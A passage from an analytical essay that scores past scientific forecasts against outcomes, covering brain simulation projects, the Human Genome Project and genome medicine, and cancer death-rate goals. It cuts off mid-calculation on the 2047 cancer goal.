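When the project ended in September 2023, its researchers had produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions and a model of around 5 million neurons in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They had also built personalised models of epileptic brains, and a trial with 356 patients was testing whether these could help surgeons find where seizures start. Nobody had simulated a whole human brain at a cellular level. Even the model of rat cortex that Markram's Blue Brain team released a year later had only 4.2 million neurons, about 0.005 percent of the number in a human brain.

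Pipa and colleagues, five experts writing for the European Commission, called the project's results impressive. They describe its specific objective as building a research infrastructure, and by that standard it did well. By the end, EBRAINS had users at 1,491 institutions, and the project had exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets.

The critics judged the project by whether it had explained or simulated the brain. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the 2014 letter, said he would have expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough.

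Both verdicts can be correct. Pipa and colleagues agree that scientists still do not fully understand the human brain, and that work linking its smallest parts to behaviour is at an early stage. The infrastructure was in the proposal from the beginning, so they did not invent an easier goal afterwards. But anyone compiling a reference class has to score the claim that came with a date. Working infrastructure does not make the Human Brain Project's dated claim correct, just as tokamaks confining a plasma by 1975 did not make Bhabha's forecast correct.

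Some neuroscientists doubt that the missed goal was worth pursuing. A modeller quoted in *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* uses hundreds of thousands of simulated neurons to study how brains combine sight and sound, and could not see what she would gain from 70 billion. Several of the project's scientists disagreed, arguing that researchers would probably need large simulations to show how the behaviour of single neurons produces the behaviour of a whole animal.

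### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be a much easier test. Its usual form has 302 neurons by the traditional count, and an ordinary computer can run a simulation of that size. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work.

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) describes the attempts. On 1 January 2010 an engineer, Giovanni Idili, tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. He and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, then founded OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration. OpenWorm's *Project Background* dates the collaboration to January 2011. Around the same time David Dalrymple began Nemaload, a parallel project at MIT to collect data from living worms. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020.

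Dalrymple abandoned Nemaload in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025. His nine-year forecast therefore has a stretch factor of at least 1.6. Some people have since used OpenWorm's slow progress to argue for long AI timelines.

OpenWorm's simulated neurons can make its model worm crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, they receive no information back from the body. BAAIWorm, which another team released in 2024, builds on OpenWorm and adds this feedback. Its worm uses 136 model neurons to zigzag toward an attractive chemical. Both models lack some of a real worm's behaviours, such as learning to avoid a smell it associates with harm.

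Most of the missing information is about how living neurons and their connections work. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how easily each neuron fires. For decades researchers could measure these properties only by placing electrodes on individual cells, about three at a time. They can now engineer worms whose neurons glow when active and film many neurons at once. In one of the larger studies that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, each recording covered about 150 neurons in the head for 16 minutes, at fewer than two frames a second. No large dataset yet covers 90 percent of the worm's neurons.

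The wiring map has also turned out to be a less reliable guide than it seemed in 1986. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from the map's predictions because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Worm simulations leave out neuropeptides, an important group of these chemicals. As many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

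Simeon and colleagues tried to estimate how much data is needed to predict a worm's brain activity. The neural networks they trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict it for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the networks would still predict only neural activity, not behaviour.

It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to the difficulty of the problem and how much to neglect. OpenWorm is a loose group of academics, and in 2021 Larson was still calling for a dedicated institute. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and they think a concentrated, well-funded effort could probably answer many of the open questions about the worm. As with fusion's demonstration plant, nobody knows how long the work would take with proper funding.

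### The maps that did get made

Mapping has gone much better. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. By October 2025 another team had released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord.

Most of the improvement came from software. In 2018 people spent an average of 11.2 hours tracing each fly neuron. By 2021 FlyWire's computers did the initial tracing, and people spent 19 minutes per neuron correcting errors, about 35 times faster. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of a finished neuron, in 2025 dollars, fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. That means the cost halved about every five and a half years over four decades.

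The largest dense map from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium, which began in 2016, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there in the living mouse, then sliced and imaged the tissue. Its software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have not corrected most of this output. By January 2025 they had corrected the axons, or output fibres, of only about 1,700 neurons.

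A project led by the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, is now trying to image up to ten cubic millimetres of brain tissue in five years, using two microscopes with 91 electron beams each. At that pace, imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. The work of proofreading the resulting map may shrink faster than the work of imaging. PATHFINDER, an AI system described in 2025, makes proofreading 84 times more productive on high-quality images, according to its developers.

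This record shows that wiring maps can be made, but not that anyone forecast them well. Calculating a stretch factor requires a date announced in advance. The Allen Institute's five-year project has one. It received its first funding in 2023, so it is due in 2028.

The fly map has also proved more useful than the worm's history would suggest. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate more than 127,000 neurons, all following the same simple rule. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model's predictions were correct in 91 percent of 164 experimental tests of feeding and grooming, which is strong evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour. But the model neurons do not fire until stimulated, and they cannot learn or move a body, so Asterisk does not count the model as a simulation of a fly.

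### Why faster computers were not enough

After his team published a simulated fragment of rat cortex in 2015, Markram named computing power as a major challenge for simulating a human brain. He told Scientific American (2015) that the rat model ran a billion calculations every 25 microseconds and that a human model would need a billion times more. The human model would therefore need about 4 × 10²² calculations per second.

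In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had given a much wider range for the human brain, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations per second, depending on how much biological detail matters. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which details a faithful model needs.

Computers have become much faster since then. In its original form, Colossus, a cluster built by the AI company xAI, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ low-precision calculations per second. That is 100,000 times the low end of the 2008 range, but about 400 times too slow for Markram's model and ten billion times too slow for the high end of the range. Zanichelli and colleagues also considered a moderately detailed simulation, in which each neuron has five segments and the brain cannot form new long-term memories.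 They conclude that a cluster like Colossus could simulate a human brain at this level of detail, provided that moving data between the chips did not slow it down too much.

Computing power therefore remains an obstacle to the most detailed human models. But a single modern GPU can run a simulation of the worm or the fly, and neither has a fully validated simulation, so computing power cannot explain the delay in those two cases. They are the best evidence that a shortage of data held the field back. Trends since the 2000s also support this explanation. Between 2004 and 2024, the processing power of leading supercomputers rose about 42,000-fold, while the rate at which scientists can record from neurons has risen only about 100-fold since 2008.

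Modellers can't easily make up for missing data by adjusting a simulation until it looks right. Many different combinations of settings can produce the same activity, so a model can match the recordings and still work differently from the brain. To rule out the wrong combinations, researchers have to disturb living neurons and see what happens, as they did in the worm experiments.

This gets harder as brains get larger. Microscopes can follow individual neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, and the best recordings capture about a million cells, or roughly 1 percent. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure both, and then applying what they learn to mammals. Scientists would still need wiring maps of the mammals' brains. At the scanning speeds Zanichelli and colleagues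 cite, imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

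## The Human Genome Project and genome medicine

The Human Genome Project finished early, and its leader forecast which medical advances would follow and by when. The project can therefore be used to test timelines for both a deliverable, the genome sequence, and a downstream goal, genome medicine. A genome is an organism's complete DNA, written in four chemical letters called bases. The human genome has about three billion bases, and sequencing means reading them in order. Genome medicine means using a patient's genes to predict, prevent and treat disease.

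### Fifteen years' work in twelve and a half

The American plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (NIH and U.S. Department of Energy, 1990), called for about $200 million a year for roughly 15 years, or $3 billion in all. Work began in October 1990, with the sequence due in 2005. In 1998 the project's leaders moved the date up to 2003. The projected time remaining had fallen from 15 years to 5 in eight years, a remaining-time slope of −1.25, which is ahead of schedule. The leaders announced a draft in June 2000 and the finished sequence in April 2003, giving a stretch factor of 0.83.

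The Human Genome Project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than originally estimated, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) from the National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American effort. Other countries contributed to the saving. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Researchers complete sequencing of human genetic code*, American laboratories did only about half of the sequencing, although their budget also paid for work on other organisms such as the mouse.

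Unlike fusion, the project received its funding. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Human Genome Project Funding*, funding ran 18 percent below $200 million a year from 1991 to 1994, passed that level in 1995 and reached $437 million in 2003.

Whether the project finished in 2003 depends on what "finished" means. Its scientists allowed fewer than one error per 10,000 letters, and gaps only where existing technology could not read the DNA reliably. By 2003 they had covered 99 percent of the regions that contain genes to that standard, with fewer than 400 gaps. They had covered just over 92 percent of the whole genome, according to yourgenome's *When was the Human Genome Project completed?* Another consortium published the first gap-free sequence in 2022, though it lacked the Y chromosome. Using 2022 as the completion date gives a stretch factor of about 2.1. The 2003 date is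 fairer, because the scientists were already using their standard in 1999 and the missing regions appear to contain very few genes.

### Why the date held

In 1990 the planners knew how to read DNA, but not how to do it cheaply enough. They aimed for 50 cents a base, and by the end the laboratories were spending less than 9 cents per finished base. The laboratories cut the cost by improving and automating Sanger sequencing, a method from the 1970s, without having to invent a replacement. They also practised on the smaller genomes of yeast (12 million bases) and the roundworm (100 million bases, finished in 1998).

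Counting sequenced bases was an easy but potentially misleading way to measure progress. The plan's target for human DNA in the first five years was only 10 million bases, about 0.3 percent of the total. A sceptic extrapolating linearly from that target would have expected the project to take 1,500 years. But the planners had chosen to work on maps and better machines first, and most of the public project's sequencing took place in the 15 months before June 2000.

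Researchers could also sequence the genome without understanding it. The 1990 plan estimated that humans have 100,000 genes, and the project's leader was still using 80,000 in 1999. The actual number of protein-coding genes is about 20,000. This error didn't affect the sequencing schedule, though it would have wrecked any schedule that depended on explaining the genome.

Competition probably helped too. In 1998, as the public project was revising its plan, two companies announced that they would sequence much of the genome themselves. One of them, Celera, led by the biologist Craig Venter, began sequencing in September 1999 and had assembled a draft nine months later. It broke the whole genome into small pieces and used a computer to put them back together. Its parent company had invested more than $1 billion in Celera and in developing the automated sequencer that both Celera and the public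 project used. The race may explain why the draft came so soon, but Celera did not go on to refine its own draft, so the public project had to finish the sequence without that competition.

### The price of a genome

Sequencing kept getting cheaper after the project ended. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which uses NHGRI's records, gives a cost per human genome of about $95 million in 2001 and $500 in 2022, a 190,000-fold drop. If the cost had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law for computer chips, it would have fallen only about 1,300-fold. The sharpest drop came in 2008, from $3 million in January to $750,000 in October, when laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once.

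Forecasters who had seen that drop were still slightly too optimistic. In 2010 Francis Collins, who had led the public project from 1993, expected the cost to fall below $1,000 in three to five years. NHGRI's figure was still above $1,000 during 2015. Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina* (2026) reports that by February 2026 one company was offering a genome for $100, half the market leader's price. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center quotes $60 for the chemicals alone.

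NHGRI's sequencing cost figures include labour and equipment but leave out most of the analysis. The cost of working out what a genome sequence means for a patient has not fallen nearly as fast.

### A check-up in 2010

*Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999) imagined a patient named John visiting his doctor in 2010. John is 23, smokes a pack a day and has high cholesterol, and his father died at 48. He takes 15 genetic tests for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent, and turns down 10 for illnesses they don't. The results put his risk of coronary artery disease at 2.5 times the average, colon cancer at 4 times and lung cancer at 6 times. His doctor prescribes drugs matched to his genes, and his cholesterol and heart risk fall to normal. He gives up smoking because of the lung cancer result.

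Joyner and Paneth, in *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019), checked many of these ideas twenty years later. Their findings, together with Collins's own review from 2010, give this record:

| John's 2010 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Genetic tests for about 25 conditions | Companies sold tests for many conditions by 2010, but most predicted poorly |
| A few genes account for each risk | Many common diseases involve hundreds of variants |
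| Genes that raise lung cancer risk sixfold | Nobody had found one by 2019 |
| Bad genetic news makes a smoker quit | A pooled analysis of 18 studies did not support this |
| Drugs matched to genes remove the extra heart risk | Genes predicted the response to more than a dozen drugs by 2010, but gene-guided doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, showed no benefit in trials |

Joyner and Paneth also point out that smoking itself raises the risk of lung cancer by 20 to 100 times, depending on the type, so John already had a much better reason to quit.

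In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) judged his record more favorably, reproducing six forecasts from an old slide and concluding that all had come true, "with some caveats". But these forecasts were easier to fulfil than the story of John. Three concerned fierce debate over embryo testing, a ban on genetic discrimination and unequal access to genetic medicine. None of these is a medical benefit, though Congress did pass a law against genetic discrimination in 2008. Collins's main medical forecast was predictive tests for a dozen conditions, but he didn't specify how well they would predict.

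In the same article, he called the clinical consequences so far "modest" and wrote that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. He had taken one of the commercial tests and found the results riveting, despite their limited medical value.

### What they said at the White House

Speakers at the draft genome's unveiling on 26 June 2000 made some promises that can be checked and some that can't. In The White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000), Bill Clinton promised a virtually error-free sequence before the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix, less than three years away. The scientists finished days before the deadline. Clinton also said, without giving dates, that genome science would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, diseases, and that doctors would increasingly cure Alzheimer's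 and cancer by attacking their genetic roots. Venter's claim that there was "at least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero within our lifetimes is too hedged to score.

In the *White House Press Briefing* (2000), Collins said that within 10 years it would be possible to offer people tests for their inherited risk of common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. He expected a complete transformation in treatment in "another 15 or 20 years". In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) wrote that genetic prediction would reach the medical mainstream in "the next decade or so".

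| Forecast | Due | Result | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sequence (1990) | 2005 | 2003 | 0.8 |
| Virtually error-free sequence (2000) | 2003 | 2003 | 1.0 |
| Tests for inherited risk on offer (2000) | 2010 | On sale by 2010, mostly weak | At most 1.0 |
| Genetic prediction in the mainstream (2001) | About 2011 | Not by 2019 | At least 1.8 |
| Treatment transformed (2000) | 2015–2020 | Not by 2026 | At least 1.3 |

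The last row uses the later end of Collins's range, and assessing it requires some judgement about what counts as a transformation. Genetics has changed the treatment of several rare diseases and some cancers, but doctors still prescribe drugs to most people with diabetes, heart disease or depression without looking at the patients' genes.

Collins led the project when it promised the sequence for 2003, and he also made the medical forecasts, so an optimistic temperament can't explain why he was right about the sequence and wrong about the medicine. He controlled the sequencing, but the medical benefits depended on what the genes turned out to do and on the work of thousands of other people.

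In 2010 he said that most of the revolution lay "in the next 10 to 20 years", according to HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10*. The midpoint of his range had fallen from 17.5 years to 15 in a decade, a slope of −0.25 for the medical goal. If that slope held, the stretch factor would be 4, but two rounded ranges are weak evidence. Butler's *Human genome at ten* reports that Nature polled more than 1,000 life scientists in 2010, and most did not expect the revolution for decades. *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021) described how medicine would continue to be transformed in the coming decade.

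Some forecasts were much further off. Collins predicted an average lifespan of 90 by 2030, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions*. American life expectancy rose from about 77 in 2000 to 79 in 2024, a gain of about two of the thirteen years the forecast required. A page of forecasts archived by Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that the number of drugs, about 500 in 2000, would grow at least sixfold by 2020. That would have required about 125 new drugs a year, but American regulators approved only roughly 50 in 2020.

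### Hundreds of small effects

In his picture of John, Collins assumed that a handful of genes would explain much of the risk of each common disease. Researchers tested this with genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at a million or more places. They found many variants linked to disease, but most had tiny effects, and together they explained only a small part of the variation in who fell ill.

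A simplified example shows why this makes prediction hard. Suppose 100 variants affect a disease, each person has an even chance of carrying each one, and each variant multiplies the risk by 1.1. Nearly three quarters of people will carry between 45 and 55 of them, which puts their risk within a factor of 1.6 of the typical person's. To reach six times the typical risk, as John did for lung cancer, someone would need at least 69, and about one person in 11,000 would have that many.

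Even a real difference in risk may not help anyone decide what to do. *Deflating the genomic bubble* (Evans, Meslin, Marteau and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder that affects about one American in 1,000 over a lifetime. A test that moves someone's risk to one in 500 or one in 2,000 makes little difference to what they should do. For common diseases, almost everyone is at substantial risk, so exercise and a good diet are sensible advice whatever the test shows. And if test results did change behaviour, people who learned that their risk was low might look after themselves less.

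Collins knew about much of this in 1999. In the same article, he called finding the genes behind common diseases a "formidable task" and discussed haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. A single mutation causes most cases, and doctors can treat the disease by drawing blood. Yet some people with the mutation never get ill, so Collins wanted more research before anyone screened the population. If prediction was that difficult for a disease with one main gene, it was unlikely to be ready in eleven years for diseases involving hundreds. The US government's Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention replied at the time that little was being invested in the studies needed to make his scenario real. This resembles the fusion researchers' defence, but more money would not have made the genetic effects any larger.

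Risk scores that add up many small genetic effects have improved since then, and they may be more useful for deciding whom to screen than for predicting whether a particular person will get a disease. In BARCODE1, a British study published in 2025, researchers offered scans and biopsies to men in the top tenth of genetic risk for prostate cancer. About 40 percent of the men who had both had cancer. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether this kind of screening saves lives.

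### From a gene to a treatment

Collins was more careful about treatments in 1999 than he was at the White House a year later. He expected them to be the main benefit of genetics, but wrote that they would generally require "many more years of intensive research". For cystic fibrosis, a lung and digestive disease caused by faults in a single gene, it took thirty years to get from finding the gene to an effective treatment for most patients. Collins's laboratory helped find the gene in 1989. In January 2019 Joyner and Paneth still described the new genetically based drugs as having modest effects at huge cost. That October, American regulators approved a three-drug combination that worked far better and suited about nine patients in ten.

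Joyner and Paneth also argued that association studies had failed to fill the drug pipeline, and that PCSK9 inhibitors, a successful class of cholesterol drugs, came from studying rare families. This objection has weakened. In December 2023 the United States approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease and the first to use CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA. Casgevy edits a patient's blood-forming cells so that they make a form of haemoglobin normally found before birth. Biologists had known the mutation behind sickle-cell disease since the 1950s, but they found the gene that Casgevy targets, BCL11A, partly through association studies in 2007 and 2008. More generally, drugs with genetic evidence behind their targets have been more than twice as likely to get through trials as drugs without it.

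Joyner and Paneth's complaint about cost still stands, since Casgevy's American list price is about $2.2 million per patient. Its approval also doesn't show that the predicted date for a complete transformation was right, because sickle-cell disease, like cystic fibrosis, has a single-gene cause. Work on common diseases started later and is harder. A treatment based on a target found in 2010 would be arriving now if it took about 15 years, as it did for BCL11A, but would not arrive until 2040 if it took as long as it did for the cystic fibrosis gene.

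## The war on cancer

Leaders of cancer campaigns promised the downstream goal, fewer people suffering and dying from cancer, and had no intermediate deliverable comparable to the finished genome sequence. Since 1969 they have repeatedly set dates for reaching that goal. American death records make the results easy to check, but whether the campaigns met their goals depends on which statistic one uses.

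### A cure by 1976

In December 1969, campaigners led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker bought full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." The advertisements quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who thought a cure was very close and that only the will, money and planning of the Moon programme were missing. They proposed conquering cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday, and in 1970 Congress passed a resolution naming the same year. Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The Act set no deadline but gave more money and independence to the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the government's main funder of cancer research.

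Genetic Literacy Project's *On the cusp of dramatic advances in cancer treatments* (2025) attributes the belief that victory was only years away to people outside science. This understates scientists' responsibility, since Farber, who shared that belief, was one of the best-known cancer doctors in the country.

He had some reason for optimism. During the 1960s doctors had begun to use combinations of drugs to cure childhood leukaemia and Hodgkin lymphoma, which had usually been fatal. Many researchers also suspected that viruses caused much of human cancer, which raised hopes of a vaccine. But viruses turned out to cause only a minority of cancers, including cervical cancer, and the drugs did much less against solid tumours such as those of the lung and bowel, which kill far more people. Tumours grow from the patient's own cells, and different tumours grow for different reasons. *Why Victory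 in the War on Cancer Remains Elusive* attributes part of the disappointment to a habit of picturing cancer instead as an outside enemy, like a bacterium, that a strong enough attack would kill.

The American Cancer Society's survival figures in *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) show how differently these diseases have responded to fifty years of research. The percentages compare patients' survival with that of similar people in the general population.

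| Cancer | Five-year survival, 1975–1977 | Five-year survival, 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin lymphoma | 72% | 89% |
| Myeloma | 25% | 62% |
| Lung | 12% | 28% |
| Brain and nervous system | 23% | 33% |
| Pancreas | 3% | 13% |
| Cervix | 69% | 68% |

One of the largest gains came in chronic myeloid leukaemia, where survival rose from 22 to 70 percent. A single fused gene drives that disease, and drugs can block the protein it makes. Most common cancers have no such single target, just as most common diseases turned out not to be caused by a single gene. A date for "the cure" therefore combined separate dates for dozens of cancers, some of which were nearly curable by 1971 while others are still far from it.

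Money is a weaker excuse here than it was for fusion. Congress roughly tripled NCI's budget between 1971 and 1976.

### Half as many deaths by 2000

In the mid-1980s NCI adopted a measurable goal of cutting the cancer death rate to half its 1980 level by 2000. Its planners counted on less smoking, better diets, more screening and wider use of the best treatments.

This rate is age-adjusted. Suppose cancer kills 20 per 100,000 people under 65 each year, and 1,000 per 100,000 older people. If a tenth of the population is over 65, the overall rate is 118 per 100,000. If that share doubles, the rate rises to 216, although the risk at each age has not changed. Statisticians remove this effect by applying each year's death rates at each age to one fixed population, so the adjusted rate in this example stays the same. American agencies use the US population of 2000.

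By that measure, NCI missed its goal almost completely. According to Siegel and colleagues, the rate rose by 0.5 percent a year until 1991 and then fell by 1 percent a year. In 2000 it was therefore only 3 or 4 percent below its 1980 level, far short of the 50 percent reduction NCI had aimed for.

John Bailar, a biostatistician who had worked at NCI for many years, and Elaine Smith argued in *Progress against Cancer?* (1986) that the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined was the best single measure of progress. That rate had risen for decades, so they concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer". They acknowledged gains against several uncommon cancers, but called the long effort to improve treatment a qualified failure and wanted more research on prevention.

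Defenders of the programme objected that a single death rate for all cancers hid the successes in children and young adults, and that deaths up to 1982 could not reflect the newest treatments. They preferred to measure survival, which had improved. In Siegel and colleagues' figures, five-year survival for all cancers rose from 49 to 63 percent between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, while the death rate ended the period about 2 percent higher.

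Five-year survival rates can rise without anyone living longer. A man who will die of prostate cancer at 70 does not count as a five-year survivor if symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, but he does if a blood test finds the same tumour at 63. Screening also finds slow-growing tumours that would never have killed anyone, and including these patients raises the survival rate too. Five-year survival for prostate cancer rose from 68 to 97 percent over those twenty years, as blood testing spread, yet its death rate was roughly 14 percent higher at the end. Wider testing also raises incidence, the rate of new diagnoses, even when the population's health has not changed.

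Bailar returned to the question with Heather Gornik in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), which reported that the cancer death rate in 1994 was 6 percent higher than in 1970, though it had fallen 1 percent since 1991. They credited the decline mainly to less smoking and earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments on mortality largely disappointing. In a reply that year, Barnett Kramer and Richard Klausner of NCI accused such critics of defeatism. They argued that the decline was real progress and that it was a mistake to set prevention against treatment.

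The downturn lasted. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, found that by 2006 the death rate was 11 percent below its 1970 level for men and 6 percent below it for women. Bailar was right about the measure and the years he studied, but his verdict on treatment has held up less well, and the later figures for breast cancer show why.

### Choosing the number afterwards

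Anyone who wants to call the war a success or a failure today can still find a suitable statistic.

| Measure, United States | Change | Verdict it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 613,352 in 2023, about 622,800 in 2025 | Losing |
| New cases, age-adjusted | Up 0.2% a year, 2012–2022 | Losing slowly |
| Five-year survival | 49% in the mid-1970s, 70% in 2015–2021 | Winning |
| Age-adjusted death rate | Down 34% from 1991 to 2023 | Winning |

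The first and last rows can both be true because the population is growing and ageing. Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, report that the age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by 1.7 percent in 2024, to 139.4 per 100,000, although about 6,500 more people died of cancer than in 2023. Provisional figures from Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, show that cancer deaths rose again in 2025. The gap is wider worldwide. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* estimates that deaths rose by 74 percent over that period while the age-standardised rate fell by 24 percent.

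The 34 percent fall is also measured from the worst year on record. Measured from 1970, just before the war began, the fall is somewhat more than a quarter, because the rate rose for two decades before it started to decline.

Someone scoring old forecasts can guard against this by using the measure the forecaster named, from the year they named. If they named none, the age-adjusted death rate is the fairest substitute, since it measures what patients care about and earlier diagnosis alone can't improve it. NCI later came to the same view. When its director Ned Sharpless explained the choice of measure for a new goal in 2022, he said one reason was that screening doesn't bias it.

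### Two goals for 2015

In 1996 the American Cancer Society, the country's largest cancer charity, challenged the nation to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. The rate had already fallen by about 5 percent. To meet the goal, it would have to keep falling by about 3.3 percent a year, but it was falling by 1 percent a year.

Researchers could already foresee the shortfall around the midpoint. CancerNetwork's *ACS may miss its goal of decreasing ca incidence by 25%* reported the society's estimate that the mortality goal might be only half met, and that new cases were falling at half the pace needed to meet a companion goal. The death rate ultimately fell by 26 percent. The American Cancer Society (2016) called this a glass half full and argued that the best goals stretch what renewed effort might achieve.

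That is a reasonable way to set a goal. A charity's challenge is closer to a sales target than to a prediction, so we can infer little about anyone's judgement from the miss. But a newspaper reader in 1996 would have seen a date and a number, with no easy way to tell whether they were a target or a prediction.

Andrew von Eschenbach, who ran NCI from 2002, aimed to "eliminate the suffering and death" due to cancer by 2015. He meant that people would still get cancer but would live with it. In The Cancer Letter's *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003), he insisted that this was not a pipe dream. When members of NCI's advisory board questioned him the next month, he denied that the expectation was unrealistic. Two years later, Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would take to reach the goal by 2010.

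Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

Von Eschenbach based the date on what he called exponential growth in knowledge, helped by new technologies such as genomics. In CancerNetwork's *Progress With a Purpose*, NCI conceded that the goal might seem "irrational and impossible", but attributed some of the doubt to people judging the pace of progress by the twentieth century. NCI was explicitly arguing for setting the base rate aside. The cost of genome sequencing was indeed falling exponentially, but the cancer death rate kept falling by only about 1.5 percent a year. Knowledge was one input among many, and its growth did not determine how fast the death rate fell. People who infer a date for AI's benefits from the growth of computing power need some reason to think that computing power determines how fast those benefits arrive.

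| Goal and year set | Due | Result | Stretch factor by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer (Congress, 1970) | 1976 | Not met | At least 9.3 |
| Halve the 1980 death rate (NCI, mid-1980s) | 2000 | Fell 3–4% | At least 2.6 |
| Halve the 1990 death rate (American Cancer Society, 1996) | 2015 | Fell 26% | At least 1.6 |
| End suffering and death from cancer (NCI, 2003) | 2015 | Not met | At least 1.9 |

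All four are censored cases. If the death rate keeps falling by 1.5 percent a year, the society's goal will be met in about 2041, which would give a stretch factor of 2.4.

Modest targets did better. *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality* (Weir, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) describes a government programme that aimed to cut death rates from selected cancers by 10 to 15 percent between 2007 and 2020. The death rate for all cancers together fell by about 18 percent over those years. The targets roughly matched the existing trend, so they were easy to hit and would have been almost no use for forecasting a breakthrough.

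### What brought the death rate down

Siegel and colleagues estimate that the fall in the cancer death rate since 1991 has prevented 4.8 million deaths, and credit less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Nobody knows exactly how much each contributed, partly because they interact. A scan that finds a tumour early saves a life only if surgeons can then remove it. The evidence for individual cancers gives a rough idea of each factor's share.

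| Cancer | Fall in death rate to 2023 | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Lung, men | 62% since 1990 | Less smoking, with help from treatment recently |
| Lung, women | 38% since 2002 | The same, but smoking fell later |
| Breast, women | 44% since 1989 | About three quarters treatment, one quarter screening |
| Prostate | 53% since 1993 | Screening and treatment |
| Bowel, men | 55% since 1980 | Less smoking, screening and treatment |

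Lung cancer accounts for just under 40 percent of the total fall in cancer mortality since 1991, as calculated from the reported rates and trends. Most of that must be due to the decline in smoking, from 42 percent of adults in 1964 to 11 percent in 2023. Screening can't explain much, because only 18 percent of eligible people had a lung scan in 2022. Smoking also causes other cancers, so its decline could account for more of the total fall than the lung cancer figures suggest, though new drugs account for some of the recent improvement in lung cancer.

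Treatment is most clearly the cause of falling deaths where a cancer is becoming more common but killing fewer people, as with leukaemia and melanoma, a skin cancer. One study that Siegel and colleagues cite credits better survival at each stage of disease with preventing nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019, equal to only about 3 percent of the cancer deaths in that decade.

The campaigners of 1971 got part of what they wanted, but through a change they had not emphasised. Much of the decline in cancer death rates came from people giving up cigarettes, and the health warnings about smoking came before the National Cancer Act.

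### Half again by 2047

In 2016 Congress gave $1.8 billion over seven years to a Cancer Moonshot championed by Joe Biden, then vice president. Its slogan was a decade's progress in five years, but it had no measure of progress. When Biden relaunched it as president in February 2022, he set a goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half in 25 years. In The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden's Moonshot 2.0 goal*, Sharpless said this meant a fall from 146 deaths per 100,000, then the latest figure, to 73. He called the goal "very achievable" because the rate had been falling for decades.

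NCI researchers soon found that the cancer death rate was not falling fast enough to halve in 25 years. *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal* reports that the rate fell 1.4 percent a year from 2000 to 2015 and 2.3 percent a year from 2016 to 2019, mostly because lung cancer mortality declined. Halving the rate would require a decline of 2.7 percent a year. At the 2016 to 2019 pace, it would fall only 44 percent by 2047.

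The later data allow a fresh calculation. The rate in 2024 was 139.4. If it falls by a fraction *r* each year, it reaches 73 after *n* years, where

139.4 × (1 − r)ⁿ = 73, so n = ln(73 ÷ 139.4) ÷ ln(1 − r)

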